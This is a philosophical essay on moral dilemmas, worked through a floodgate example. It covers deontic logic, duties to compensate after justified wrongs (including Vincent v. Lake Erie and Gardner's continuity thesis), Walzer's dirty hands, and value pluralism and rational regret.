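Beirlaen accepts Williams's picture of moral conflict but thinks Williams went too far by entirely dropping agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. If Mary has promised to meet one friend at the gym at seven and another at the airport at ten, and has time to do both, she will naturally conclude that she ought to meet both. Sometimes the principle is necessary. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist, so he also ought not to fight. He clearly ought to perform alternative service, but deriving this requires agglomeration to combine his two obligations into a single obligation both to fight or serve and not to fight.

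Beirlaen therefore restricts the principle to cases where the agent can do both things: if OA and OB, and it is possible to do A and B together, then O(A & B). Smith can serve without fighting, so his two obligations combine. The official can't both keep the ground dry and save the town, so her obligations don't combine, and the second proof stops before line 8. She still has each obligation, but she isn't obliged to fulfil both together.

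The repair can still fail. Suppose we describe the official as having a duty to open the gate and a duty not to. If she ought not to open it, then by inheritance she ought either not to open it or to give away her house, because anyone who doesn't open it does one or the other. She can open the gate and give away her house, so Beirlaen's rule lets us combine this new duty with the duty to open the gate. To meet the combined duty, she must open the gate and give away her house. By the same reasoning, she ought to do anything she could do while opening the gate.

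This comes close to what Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call *deontic explosion*, in which a conflict between two obligations makes everything obligatory. They argue that a logic that tolerates conflicts must not allow this. Beirlaen's way of writing conflicts helps prevent it. He follows Williams in describing the official's duties as keeping the ground dry and saving the town. Only the height of the river prevents her from doing both, so logic alone doesn't yield a duty to give away her house. But this works only if inheritance is limited to what follows by logic. If it also covered physical necessity, as it does in the first proof, her duty to save the town would give her a duty to flood the ground, and the duty to give away her house would follow. Beirlaen expects that a system built on his rule might avoid known problems of this kind, but he leaves the details to later work.

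### Giving up "ought implies can"

E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg took dilemmas as a counterexample to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Without that principle, the official has more obligations than Williams gave her. She ought to keep the ground dry, she ought to save the town and, by agglomeration, she ought to do both. Nobody could have met the third obligation, but Tessman accepts that a moral failure can be unavoidable.

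Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has gone furthest in looking for independent reasons to doubt that "ought" implies "can". In one of his examples, which Beirlaen discusses, Adams ought to meet Brown in a bar at five. He has to leave work by 4:30 to get there, but at 4:30 he decides to stay. He can then no longer make it, so if "ought" implies "can", he no longer ought to meet Brown at five, which looks like far too easy a way to escape an obligation.

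Beirlaen replies that someone who deliberately makes himself unable to do his duty is not behaving in the rational way that morality presupposes, and he doubts that anything morally relevant can be said about such a person. But Brown, sitting in the bar, probably has a moral complaint against him. The reply is even less convincing for the official. She too deliberately made herself unable to keep her word, by turning the wheel, but she did so rationally and for an excellent reason.

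A supporter of the principle can give a better answer by considering when the obligation applied. Adams had the obligation until 4:30 and broke it by staying, and its later lapse doesn't undo the breach. Likewise, the official's obligation to keep the ground dry may have ended when the water reached the graves, but a complaint about how it ended can outlast it. "Ought implies can" is therefore compatible with her still owing the community something, as long as it is something she can do now.

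Giving up "ought implies can" doesn't answer the first proof, which never uses it. Lemmon thought that a deontic logic without deontic consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes, so on his view we would have to give up inheritance too. John Holbo suggests, less drastically, that all these principles are true only in ideal worlds. In ours, they are rules of thumb by which a person in a conflict should keep looking for a permissible option, although there may not be one.

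### Denying that there are dilemmas

Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist keep the principles and reject one of the first three lines. Earl Conee and Zimmerman hold that the principles are true simply because of what "ought" means, so the official cannot have had both obligations. They conclude that line 1 is false because saving the town was more important, so she had no obligation to keep the burial ground dry at the time of the flood. Donagan reaches the same conclusion from the tacit conditions he found in every moral rule.

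This leaves very little of the losing obligation. The opponent can still say that the promise gave her *a* reason to keep the gate shut, that the loss is regrettable, and even that she should explain herself to the community. But he can't base any of this on an unmet obligation, because in his view she met all her obligations.

Sophie's case needs a different treatment, because neither child's claim outweighs the other's. Zimmerman argues that she has a single *disjunctive* duty, to save one child or the other. In symbols, O(A or B) holds, but neither OA nor OB does. A woman who can afford a worthwhile gift to only one of several good charities has a duty of the same form, and once she has given to one, she has done everything required of her.

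The disjunctive reply wouldn't work for the official, because a duty to keep her promise *or* save the town would permit her to let the town drown. It also works less well for Sophie than for the woman choosing a charity, because Sophie seems to face a *prohibition dilemma*, in which every option is forbidden. If handing over either child is forbidden, it is hard to see how she could have a duty to hand over one or the other.

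Even where the reply works, it leaves Sophie's relation to the child she didn't save out of the account of what she ought to have done. On this view, she met her only duty in full by saving one child, so the child who died has no complaint, just as the charity that received nothing has none.

Many philosophers think that logic should be neutral between moral theories, so a deontic logic that rules out dilemmas is a bad one, whether or not dilemmas exist. Nair disagrees. He regards logic as a very abstract theory of reality, answerable to the same evidence as ethics, with neither having priority. If he is right, the two proofs give some reason to doubt that there are dilemmas, and a convincing dilemma gives some reason to doubt the principles the proofs rely on. But if the only reason for rejecting a principle is that it rules out dilemmas, the result is a standoff. The compensation and wedding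 examples matter because they count against inheritance whatever one thinks about Sophie's case.

### Default logic: reasons that lose but remain

Instead of patching the principles one at a time, some logicians start from reasons and work out obligations from them. *Default logic* is a system for reasoning with rules that hold unless something interferes. From "Tweety is a bird" we conclude that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, treats reasons for action in the same way. Each default has a premise and a conclusion, and some defaults may be stronger than others. A *scenario* is a set of defaults that the agent might act on. Relative to a scenario, a default is:

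- *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario;
- *conflicted* if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them;
- *defeated* if a stronger triggered default supports the opposite conclusion;
- *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is *stable* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Apart from some complications about circular reasoning, each stable scenario produces an *extension*, the set of everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of its defaults.

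Suppose that the facts in the floodgate case are P, that the official promised to keep the ground dry, and T, that the town will drown unless she opens the gate. G stands for opening the gate. There are two defaults:

- δ1: P → ¬G. The promise is a reason not to open the gate.
- δ2: T → G. The danger to the town is a reason to open it.

Suppose first that neither default is stronger. Two of the four possible scenarios are then stable. The scenario with only δ1 is stable because accepting ¬G makes δ2 conflicted, and the scenario with only δ2 is stable for the same reason. The empty scenario is unstable because both defaults are binding in it and it contains neither. The scenario with both defaults is unstable because their conclusions contradict each other, so both are conflicted. There are therefore two extensions, one in which she opens the gate and one in which she leaves it shut.

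*Reasons as Defaults*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes two ways Horty's book derives obligations from extensions. In the first, the agent ought to do whatever is in at least one extension. The official ought to open the gate and also ought not to, but no extension contains both, so it doesn't follow that she ought to do both. Smith the pacifist has only one extension, in which his two obligations combine, so it follows that he ought to perform alternative service. This is the result Beirlaen wanted from agglomeration, and it avoids the explosion because giving away her house is in neither of the official's extensions. Horty's logic gives up deontic consistency but still yields Smith's conclusion, whereas Lemmon expected only truisms and paradoxes from such a logic.

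In the second, the agent ought to do only what is in *every* extension, which rules out conflicts. For Sophie, this gives the disjunctive duty. She saves the first child in one extension and the second in the other, so the two extensions agree only that she saves one or the other. Logicians call this a *floating conclusion*, because each extension supports it for a different reason.

Horty distrusts some floating conclusions. In his example, a man wants to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits half a million dollars. His reliable brother tells him that their mother is leaving him her half million and their father is leaving him nothing. His equally reliable sister says it is the other way round. On either account he gets the money, but at least one of them is wrong and both may be, so he would be rash to pay. This worry doesn't apply to Sophie,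 because her reasons for saving each child are both good. In the model, her disjunctive duty rests on each child's separate claim, so a philosopher who accepts the duty can't easily say that there were never two claims.

In the official's case, as described, the two defaults are not equally strong. If δ2 is stronger than δ1, then δ1 is defeated and only the scenario containing δ2 is stable. Both ways of deriving obligations then imply that she ought to open the gate and has no obligation to leave it shut. Her promise is still a reason to leave it shut, because Horty counts the premise of any triggered default as a reason, and her having made the promise still triggers δ1.

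Horty also lets some defaults *exclude* others, and an excluded default isn't triggered at all. In an example he takes from Joseph Raz, Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests when choosing a school. Colin would normally weigh the damage that private schools do to public education, but his promise excludes it. Similarly, if the community had released the official from her promise, the release would exclude δ1, and the promise would no longer give her a reason that had to be overridden. The difference between overriding a default and excluding it is close to Fives's distinction between defeating a reason and cancelling it.

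Someone could object that it isn't enough for the losing reason to remain among the official's reasons, since Ross's theory already gave her that much. Relying on the rules alone also risks clearing her of responsibility. Broersen, Dyrkolbotn and Pedersen (2016), in *Arguments, responsibilities and moral dilemmas in abductive default logic*, assume that an agent isn't responsible for what its rules dictate, so a rule-based agent becomes responsible only when it faces a "dilemma" about how to apply them. On that assumption, an official who followed the ranking of δ2 over δ1 would bear no responsibility for the graves. But she turned the wheel, and the ranking seems better suited to justifying that act than to relieving her of responsibility for it.

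### Duties that arise from a breach

Default logic gives the official nothing further to do about her promise. For that, logicians use *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which apply only when someone has not met another obligation. They are familiar from law, where a contract may require a supplier to deliver on Monday and to pay a penalty if he doesn't. Standard deontic logic handles them badly, as Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with a puzzle about a man who ought to go to the help of his neighbours. It can be retold about the official:

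1. She ought to keep the burial ground dry.
2. It ought to be that, if she keeps it dry, she tells the community that the graves are safe.
3. If she doesn't keep it dry, she ought not to tell them that the graves are safe.
4. She doesn't keep it dry.

All four can be true together. But in standard deontic logic, 1 and 2 imply that she ought to tell them the graves are safe, while 3 and 4 imply that she ought not to, and deontic consistency rules out having both obligations. Rewriting 2 in the form of 3, or 3 in the form of 2, doesn't help, because one of the sentences then follows trivially from another, and the formal version no longer captures what that sentence meant.

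Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, solve the puzzle with a new connective, ⊗. A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory, and if the agent doesn't do A, B is obligatory and repairs the breach. Whenever one rule requires A and another requires B if A hasn't happened, they combine the rules into A ⊗ B. In the puzzle, sentences 1 and 3 become a single rule: keep the ground dry, or else don't tell them that it is safe. The rule in sentence 2 applies only if she keeps the ground dry, which she didn't. So she ought not to tell them, and no contradiction follows.

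Chains can be longer, as in A ⊗ R ⊗ E. Let A again be keeping the ground dry, R providing a new burial ground, and E giving the community a public explanation and an apology. The chain requires her to keep the ground dry, to provide a new burial ground if she doesn't, and to explain and apologise if she does neither. Governatori and Rotolo call a state of affairs *ideal* if it meets the first obligation, *sub-ideal* if it breaches the first but meets a later one, and *non-ideal* if it breaches them all. If she floods the old ground and provides a new one, the result is sub-ideal. A breach may also have alternative repairs. When John eats the cake his mother was keeping for guests, she might tell him to buy another or apologise.

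Governatori and Rotolo insist that an obligation stays in force when someone violates it. They contrast this with the rule that birds fly, which doesn't hold for Tweety. The losing obligation, A, is still first in the chain after the flood, so the outcome never counts as ideal, however well the official makes amends.

The floodgate case also includes a duty to save the town. She can do that only by flooding the ground, so we can write this duty as ¬A. With a single repair for breaching A, the rules are A ⊗ R and ¬A. Governatori and Rotolo would call this conflict merely apparent, because the breach of one of the two duties can be repaired. If she keeps the ground dry, she breaches the duty to the town, which has no repair, and the result is non-ideal. If she floods the ground and provides a replacement, she meets the duty to the town and repairs the breach of the other duty. The result is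 sub-ideal, but it is the best she can do. In Sophie's case neither duty has a repair, so the conflict is genuine.

So the logic favours opening the gate, but for an odd reason. The rules give lives no more weight than graves, and saving the town is preferred only because there is a repair for the graves and none for the town. If a legislator attached a fine to letting a town drown, each breach would have a repair, and the logic would no longer favour either choice. Repairability is a sensible tiebreaker but a poor substitute for a ranking. Governatori and Rotolo treat conflicts and breaches as separate problems and leave the reader to add a method for resolving genuine conflicts. They report that their connective combines easily with *defeasible logic*, a relative of default logic that does rank rules, and that the combination works well for business contracts.

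A community that holds its burial ground sacred may have a deeper objection. Governatori and Rotolo suggest that the person subject to such a rule has two options, "do x or you will be sanctioned", with the second acceptable as an exception. That fits a supplier who finds it cheaper to pay the penalty than to deliver on Monday. But the community never offered the official a choice between leaving the graves alone and buying it other land. If nothing could replace what it lost, then R doesn't really repair the breach of A, and writing A ⊗ R wrongly treats the loss as one that can be made good. It would be more accurate to keep two separate rules, the original duty and a duty to do something for the community once the official has breached it, without implying that meeting the second makes up for breaching the first. Their system doesn't allow this, because it automatically joins them into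 a chain.

Lang (2020) showed that a substantial part of this logic can be translated into classical modal logic, the older family of systems that includes standard deontic logic. But in either notation, someone first has to supply the rule that if the old burial ground floods, the community is owed a new one or an apology. The logic can be used to derive what follows from that rule, but not to determine whether the official owes the community either of them.

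## What is owed afterwards: apology, compensation and penance

Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still make it up to the promisee somehow. This is puzzling because people usually owe amends for doing something wrong. A driver who runs a red light and dents another car pays for the repair because the accident was his fault. Ross's promise-breaker was not at fault, because keeping the promise would have been worse. If he owes the promisee anything, a justified act can create an obligation to make amends, and it isn't obvious why it would.

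### The cabin and the freezer

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, gives an example of a debt that is hard to deny. A backpacker caught in an unexpected blizzard in the high mountains will die unless she finds shelter. She finds a locked cabin, boarded up for the winter, and smashes a window to get in. She stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. She is surely justified, but Feinberg thinks almost everyone would agree that she owes the owner for the food, the window and the furniture, for the same reason that a borrower has to return what he borrowed.

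Feinberg concludes that the owner's right was still in force when she broke in. If she had not infringed any of his rights, he might deserve her sympathy or charity, but she could hardly owe him compensation.

His argument relies on a distinction from Thomson's *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976). If someone has a right that a certain thing be so, anyone who makes it not so *infringes* the right, but *violates* it only if she acts wrongly or unjustly in doing so. The backpacker therefore infringed the owner's right without violating it.

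In Thomson's own example, a child will die unless he gets some protein quickly, and the only available source is a steak in the locked freezer of a neighbour who is away for the weekend. Thomson thinks she may break in and take the steak, but must then replace it and pay for the damage.

Thomson uses the case against philosophers who think that nobody can ever permissibly infringe a right. They have to say that the neighbour had no right against this break-in. Perhaps he only has a right that people not break in *wrongly*, or that they not break in unless they have a starving child to feed. Donagan's tacit conditions would limit a promise in the same way. Thomson replies that on either description the person who broke in did nothing that the neighbour had a right against, and so would owe him nothing. Rights with built-in exceptions also can't explain why a break-in is permissible, because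 we have to decide when break-ins are permissible before we know which exceptions to build in.

Thomson thinks the debt shows "conclusively" that she infringed a right. This is too strong if such a debt could have another source. And in some of her cases, permissible harm leaves no debt. She thinks a trolley driver whose brakes have failed may turn onto a side track, killing one workman instead of five, and needn't compensate the dead man's heirs. But she thinks she would owe compensation if she had to kill someone who threatened her life through no fault of his own, because she would be taking his life to save hers. Feinberg similarly thinks that if an attacker ties a child to the front of his tank, someone who blows up the tank in self-defence owes the attacker's heirs nothing but has a strong obligation to the child's parents.

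The official at the floodgate looks rather like the trolley driver, since she turned a danger away from many people and gained nothing by it. If the driver owes nothing, perhaps the official doesn't either. But she had made a promise to the community, whereas the driver had promised the workman nothing. Thomson also leaves open the possibility that the driver infringed the workman's right and still owes no compensation.

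### Vincent v. Lake Erie

The best-known legal example is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth on 27 November 1905 when a storm began. By ten that night, when the crew finished unloading, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour. They signalled for a tug, but none could come. Casting off would have set the ship adrift, so they kept her tied to the dock and replaced each rope as it chafed or broke, sometimes with a larger one. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing her against the dock.

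The dock's owners sued the shipowner for $1,200, alleging negligence, and a jury awarded them $500, according to the Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910). On appeal, the judges upheld the award but rejected the charge of negligence, because the crew had moored in a proper place, nobody could have expected such a storm, and holding the ship fast was good seamanship.

Justice O'Brien, writing for the majority, distinguished damage caused by bad luck from damage that someone chooses to inflict. If the ropes had broken without negligence and the ship had hit another dock, its owner would have owed nothing. But the crew saved the ship by deliberately holding it where it would batter this dock. O'Brien compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can. If the crew had taken a valuable cable lying on the dock, nobody would doubt that they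 had to pay for it, however badly they needed it.

O'Brien also cited a Vermont case in which a dock owner's employee had cast off a boat during a storm. The Vermont court made the dock owner pay for the damage to the boat, and O'Brien thought that if the boat had stayed and damaged the dock, the boat's owner would have had to pay. So a dock owner may not turn a boat away in a storm, but he can claim compensation afterwards for damage to the dock. Thomson says something very similar about the freezer.

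Two judges dissented. Justice Lewis argued that if the master had taken due care, the damage was an inevitable accident, and replacing the ropes didn't change that. He also thought that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it accepts the risk of storms. His point about the ropes seems fair, but the majority could have relied on the crew's decision to stay, whichever ropes they used. His point about risk is stronger, because a dock owner can charge more to cover it. It wouldn't help the official, though, because the community took no fee and accepted no risk of flooding, and she had promised that it wouldn't be flooded.

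The case shows that a court can require payment without finding fault, but it leaves the reason for the payment open. Gardner (2011), in *What is Tort Law For?*, reads it as a case of trespass, in which the shipowner committed a justified wrong and owed damages for it. Others read it as a case of unjust enrichment, in which nobody did wrong but the shipowner kept a benefit at someone else's expense.

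### Gardner's continuity thesis

Gardner, a legal philosopher, borrows an example from Neil MacCormick. A father promises to take his children to the beach today. Then one of his students gets into serious trouble, only he can help, and helping takes most of the day. He is right to help, but he is now bound to take the children tomorrow if he can, although he never promised that.

The original obligation can't explain this by itself, because it was an obligation to go today, which is no longer possible. Gardner argues that a person either meets an obligation or doesn't, but can partly satisfy the reasons behind it. One reason to keep the promise was to spare the children disappointment, and the father can still spare them some of it. So, other things being equal, the reasons for the first obligation justify a second obligation to do the next best thing. Gardner calls this the *continuity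 thesis*. If tomorrow is wet, the next best thing may be the beach on the next sunny day, or a trip to the ice rink.

In a passage Psarras quotes from a later book, Gardner says that this new duty is owed to the person one wronged. So the father can't discharge it by taking someone else's children to the beach.

The father's excellent reason for breaking his promise doesn't change any of this. Gardner distinguishes between *committing a wrong*, which means breaching an obligation, and *acting wrongly*, which means doing something unjustified. The father committed a wrong against his children but didn't act wrongly.

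Gardner also thinks that the next best thing always falls short. If part of a reason can no longer guide any action, that part becomes a reason for regret, and sometimes for guilt or remorse. He thinks these feelings can be rational even if they achieve nothing. He therefore rejects the view, popularized by Oliver Wendell Holmes, that breaking a contract and paying damages is as good as keeping it.

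Gardner's account improves on Thomson's because it shows how to work out what is owed. We ask why the obligation existed and which of those reasons someone can still satisfy. Critics have objected to how Gardner treats the role of wrongdoing in justifying these duties, and *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends him. One difficulty is that other people may share the father's reasons. If all that matters is sparing the children disappointment, their grandmother could take them to the beach just as well. To explain why the duty is the father's, Gardner needs to count reasons that only he can satisfy, such as the children being able to rely on *him*. Promises usually involve reasons like that.

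### Sharing the cost, or ordinary decency

Someone can agree that the backpacker should pay and still deny that she infringed a right. Perhaps she should pay simply because she kept her life while the cabin's owner lost his furniture, and it would be unfair to leave the whole loss with him. O'Brien's opinion suggests something similar when it mentions governments that have to compensate owners after taking private property in an emergency. On this view, whoever benefited should pay, whether or not they did the damage.

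If the *Reynolds* had battered the dock all night and then sunk anyway, her owner would have gained nothing, but most people would probably still expect him to pay for the dock. A defender of cost-sharing could reasonably answer that he should pay because the crew were taking a risk on his behalf, but this comes close to admitting that they had no right to risk the dock.

Simon Blackburn suggests that people may have reason to make it up to someone even when there was no moral conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example in which a coach rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. The coach will probably still talk to Belinda, encourage her and give her some tips. This is basic decency, and it doesn't show that Belinda had a claim to a place on the team.

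Blackburn is right that a kind word afterwards proves very little. But the cabin's owner can demand his money from the backpacker, whereas Belinda can't demand the tips from the coach. A coach who didn't give them would be unkind but wouldn't owe her anything. Decency explains why the backpacker might write the owner a grateful letter, but not why she has to pay him.

McConnell takes a position between these. He thinks that a person who breaks a promise in order to help someone in need has done no wrong, but that it is often appropriate for her to apologise or explain herself, because this promotes important moral values. If she has done no wrong, though, it is less clear what she would be apologising for. Gardner treats apology as the expression of a feeling, such as regret or guilt. This makes it quite different from compensation, because the backpacker can have a clerk post her cheque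 but has to be sorry herself.

### When nobody can restore what was lost

The explanations differ more when the loss has no price, as with a death or a desecrated grave, than when it has one, as with a window, a steak or a dock.

If Thomson and Feinberg are right, a person can owe amends even when no amends would be adequate, because a right doesn't disappear when nobody can make up for infringing it. But they say little about how to make amends in such cases. Feinberg says only that the man who killed the child on the tank must set things straight "somehow" with her parents.

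Gardner argues that a person who has injured somebody can't undo the injury, but if one reason not to injure people is that injuries make their lives worse, the injurer can still serve that reason by paying for medical care and lost earnings. Gardner doesn't think money for pain or bereavement repairs anything in this sense. He thinks the law awards it mainly to ease resentment, and that it works because it resembles real repair. He should therefore expect money for a ruined grave to be a gesture at best, and most of what remains to be a reason for regret.

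Cost-sharing is hard to apply here because sharing a loss requires putting a figure on it. A community that holds its graves sacred will refuse to name a figure, and may take an offer as a sign that the official thinks she has bought the graves. The view still works for things that have a price, such as land for a new cemetery. Decency avoids this problem, since anyone can visit and express sorrow. But decent people would do that for a community that had been promised nothing, and a broken promise ought to make some difference to what is owed.

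Gardner's account handles these cases best, but what it implies depends heavily on which reasons we think the promise served. If the promise served only to keep the remains undisturbed, the official has no next best thing to do, and so owes the community nothing further under the continuity thesis.

### Dirty hands

Some philosophers also ask what the person who made the choice should suffer for it. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, describes a politician who has won office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within a day, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings.

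Walzer thinks that a politician can do the right thing in such a case and still be guilty of a moral crime. He calls this having *dirty hands*, a name he adapted from a play by Sartre, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. The politician should, in his view, believe that he is guilty and be willing to bear that guilt, not just feel sad, as Augustine thought a good soldier would about killing in a just war. Walzer thinks this is the only evidence the politician can give us that he is good enough for politics but not too good for it.

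An obvious objection is that the position is incoherent, because nobody can do wrong by doing what is right. Walzer considers a utilitarian version, in which moral rules only summarize what has usually worked best, so a politician who breaks one for a good enough reason has committed no crime and may even be proud of himself. Walzer replies that people who break such rules don't talk that way. They offer excuses, which admit a fault, as well as justifications, which deny one. Hamlet claims to be both cruel and kind when he says "I must be cruel only to be kind".

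R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, thought that a good man would feel guilty about breaking a rule even when he should break it, and that this guilt was useful because it stops people from breaking rules too readily. Walzer objects that anyone who fully accepted this explanation would have no reason to believe he was guilty, and would probably stop feeling guilty.

Walzer's evidence about how people talk shows that they believe in justified wrongs, but they could be mistaken. Gardner's distinction answers the charge of incoherence better. The politician committed a wrong against the prisoner by breaching an obligation to him, but he didn't act wrongly if the order was justified. Those two claims are consistent, but they don't show that he should be penalized. The father who missed the trip to the beach also committed a justified wrong, and nobody thinks he should do penance. Walzer needs a further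 claim, that some acts are so bad that a person should suffer for doing them even if we would have blamed him for refusing. He accepts the odd result that, if moral rules were enforceable against politicians, we would honour such a man for the good he did and punish him for the bad.

Walzer discusses three models of the price:

- **Machiavelli's prince** has to learn "how not to be good". If he succeeds, his reward is power and glory. Machiavelli names no penalty and doesn't tell us what the prince thinks of himself.
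- **Max Weber's tragic hero** knowingly gives up his soul for the sake of politics, and he suffers for it ever after. Walzer's complaint is that this man sets his own price, so we may suspect him of hypocrisy or masochism. His suffering sometimes needs public expression, and it also needs a limit, because we don't want leaders who have lost their souls.
- **Albert Camus's just assassins** are revolutionaries in tsarist Russia who kill and then willingly go to their execution. They pay a definite penalty for a definite crime, and Camus thinks that this ends their guilt.

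Walzer prefers Camus's model, without the executions, because it makes us ask what penance would fit the crime. He compares it to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. He also mentions Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, who distinguished killing in war from murder but suggested that soldiers who had killed should abstain from communion for three years. Walzer admits, however, that outside the confessional no authority exists to set or enforce a politician's penance.

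*Political Violence* (2023) gives another reason to expect a remainder in such cases. Political leaders often justify violence by appealing to a whole conception of morality, and it is unclear how much weight that should have. This makes it hard to show that the result fully cancelled the evil of the violence.

None of Walzer's three models includes an apology to the prisoner whom the politician tortured or treatment for his injuries, although Weber's hero suffers and Camus's assassins die. Walzer mentions reparation only in a footnote, where he reports Robert Nozick's suggestion that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. For anyone who thinks the remainder is mainly an unmet claim, that footnote matters more than the three models.

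### What the official owes the community

The official can begin by asking why she made her promise. One purpose was to leave the dead undisturbed. Nobody can do that now, so she can only regret it. But the promise probably also let people visit their dead, and it gave the community some say over what happened to them. She can still serve these purposes in part by helping the community make a place of remembrance, if it wants one, and by letting its members decide what happens to the old ground. If she replaced the cemetery without asking them, she would be overriding them again.

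She doesn't have to pay for all this herself. The owner of the *Reynolds* paid for a decision the ship's master made. The town survived because the community bore the loss, so the town has good reason to meet the cost, as a company might if its AI system had opened the gate. But the promise was hers, and the town can't explain or apologise in her place. She can truthfully tell the community that she broke her word and is sorry for what they lost as a result, without saying she should have let the town flood.

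The case for penance is weaker. The official did nothing comparable to torture, and her private suffering would not benefit the community. Walzer's point about Weber's hero is still useful, because a public hearing where she answered the community's questions would give her regret an outward form and an end. He adds that the victims of a justified crime might absolve the person who committed it, but history can't. The community, if anyone, can tell her that she has done enough, and the town's good fortune doesn't show that she has.

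She also has a duty to make such a choice less likely in later floods. In 1980, Ruth Marcus argued that people ought to conduct their lives and arrange their institutions so that fewer moral conflicts arise. She thought that recognising that dilemmas are real, and leave a moral remainder whatever one does, gives people a motive to do this. Martha Nussbaum draws a similar lesson for public policy from asking whether any available option is free of serious wrongdoing. Philosophers who deny that there are dilemmas can also accept the duty, since anyone who regrets a loss has reason to prevent the next one.

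Marcus's duty needs some limit, because the easiest way to avoid conflicts is to promise nothing and care about very little. If the official had never given her word, she would have found it easier to open the gate, but the community would have had no protection from the engineers who were considering using its land. She would do better to improve her chances of keeping all her promises. She could press for a second channel to carry floodwater away from both the town and the graves, and for a plan to evacuate the town in time. When she next promises to keep someone's land dry, she can tell them how large a flood would force her to break the promise, and ask what they would want her to do then.

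## Whether regret requires more than one value

The official at the floodgate gave up graves to save lives, and many philosophers would say she has something to regret because these are different kinds of good. *Value pluralism* is the view that there are several fundamental values that do not reduce to one. *Value monism* is the view that there is only one fundamental value, and that all good things are good because of it. Hedonists, for example, are monists who think this value is pleasure. If only pluralists can make sense of regret after a right choice, monists have to either give up their theory or deny that such regret makes sense.

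Johnson (1996) presents the case against monism as a puzzle. You take the most pleasant holiday you can, and afterwards you regret not having gone somewhere almost as pleasant. This regret seems reasonable, but choosing the less pleasant holiday would have been irrational, so you appear to regret not having done something irrational, which doesn't seem reasonable. A pluralist can escape the puzzle by saying that the two holidays offered different kinds of good, so the one you gave up was worse overall but offered more of its own kind of good. If they offered only different amounts of the same good, the better holiday gave you all the good you would have got from the other one, and more.

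Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, illustrates the idea with two choices. In the first, someone who rightly picks a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one would be silly to feel she had missed out. In the second, taken from Michael Stocker's *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), she can lie on a beach, which would be very pleasant, or discuss philosophy, which would modestly improve her understanding. Even if the beach would make for a better day, it offers no understanding, so some regret seems reasonable.

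McIntyre (1996) breaks the argument into steps:

1. Regret for a lesser good is rational only if the greater good that the agent chose does not include it.
2. The greater good does not include the lesser one only if they are different kinds of good.
3. Therefore, regret for a lesser good is rational only if the two are different kinds of good.

The milkshake example makes step 1 plausible, because the large milkshake contains everything the medium one does and more. Step 2 is the controversial step.

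### Stocker's conditions

Stocker didn't think that all regret requires plural values. A monist can regret her own weakness of will. She can also regret that the best option wasn't better than it was, or that she can't give somebody more of a good thing. As Stocker (1996) summarises the book, his argument concerns regret for doing one thing rather than another, when three conditions hold:

- the agent could have done the other thing;
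- she believes that she should do what she does, even rather than the other thing;
- her regret is rational.

These conditions rule out the easiest monist explanations of the official's regret. She can't be regretting a mistake, since she believes she was right to open the gate, and she isn't wishing for something impossible, since she could have left it shut.

Elinor Mason's encyclopedia entry *Value Pluralism* (2006) reports that Stocker found at least two sorts of conflict that require plural values. In one, the options have different advantages, as going to the beach and having a discussion do. In the other, the agent chooses between doing things at different times. Stocker thought that a good becomes a different value when it comes at a different time, and that a monist can't allow for this.

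### Hurka on instances and kinds

Thomas Hurka argued against step 2 in "Monism, Pluralism, and Rational Regret" (1996). He believes in several kinds of good, so he was defending monists only against this one argument. He agreed that the lesser good must be distinct from the greater one, but he thought a different *instance* of the same kind of good was distinct enough.

Hooker (1996) gives the central example. Pleasure is the only good, and you can give either 5 units of it to A or 10 units to B. You should choose B. If the choice had been between 5 and 10 units for B, the 10 would have included the 5, and there would be nothing to regret. But B's 10 units don't include A's 5. You can regret that A gets nothing without believing in any good besides pleasure.

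Hurka made the same point about time. If you choose a greater pleasure at one time over a lesser pleasure at another, the pleasure you get doesn't include the one you gave up.

His remaining case concerns one person at one time, who chooses the greater pleasure of eating bagels over the lesser pleasure of discussing philosophy. The answer depends on what pleasure is. On a view Hurka associates with Jeremy Bentham, pleasure is a single uniform sensation, and the bagels simply provide more of it. Hurka preferred to say that all pleasures feel pleasant but each also has its own felt qualities. On his view, the pleasure of eating bagels doesn't include the pleasure of philosophy, although both are good only because they are pleasant.

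Hurka thought a monist could emphasize her monism by treating a day with 15 units from bagels and none from philosophy as equal in value to a day with 10 from bagels and 5 from philosophy. Brook (1996) replies that a pluralist could also easily rank the two days equally. This seems right, so we can't tell whether someone is a monist just from how she ranks her options.

### The proportionality view

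So far, this shows only that something is missing. To explain why regret is fitting, Hurka appealed to the *proportionality view*, on which we should love good things in proportion to how good they are. Suppose x is a greater good than y. If neither exists, you should want both, but x more. If both exist, you should take pleasure in both, but more in x. If x exists because you chose it over y, you should be pleased about x and regret, less strongly, that y doesn't exist. With 10 units for B and 5 for A, your regret should be about half as strong as your pleasure.

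Hurka called regret "rational" if it is fitting in itself, whether or not it does any good. Surely you can want y, the option not chosen, before you choose without thinking of it as a different kind of good from x, and Hurka thought the same was true of regretting it afterwards. This is probably his best argument. A pluralist who disagrees has to explain why regretting y after choosing x requires a second value when wanting y beforehand did not.

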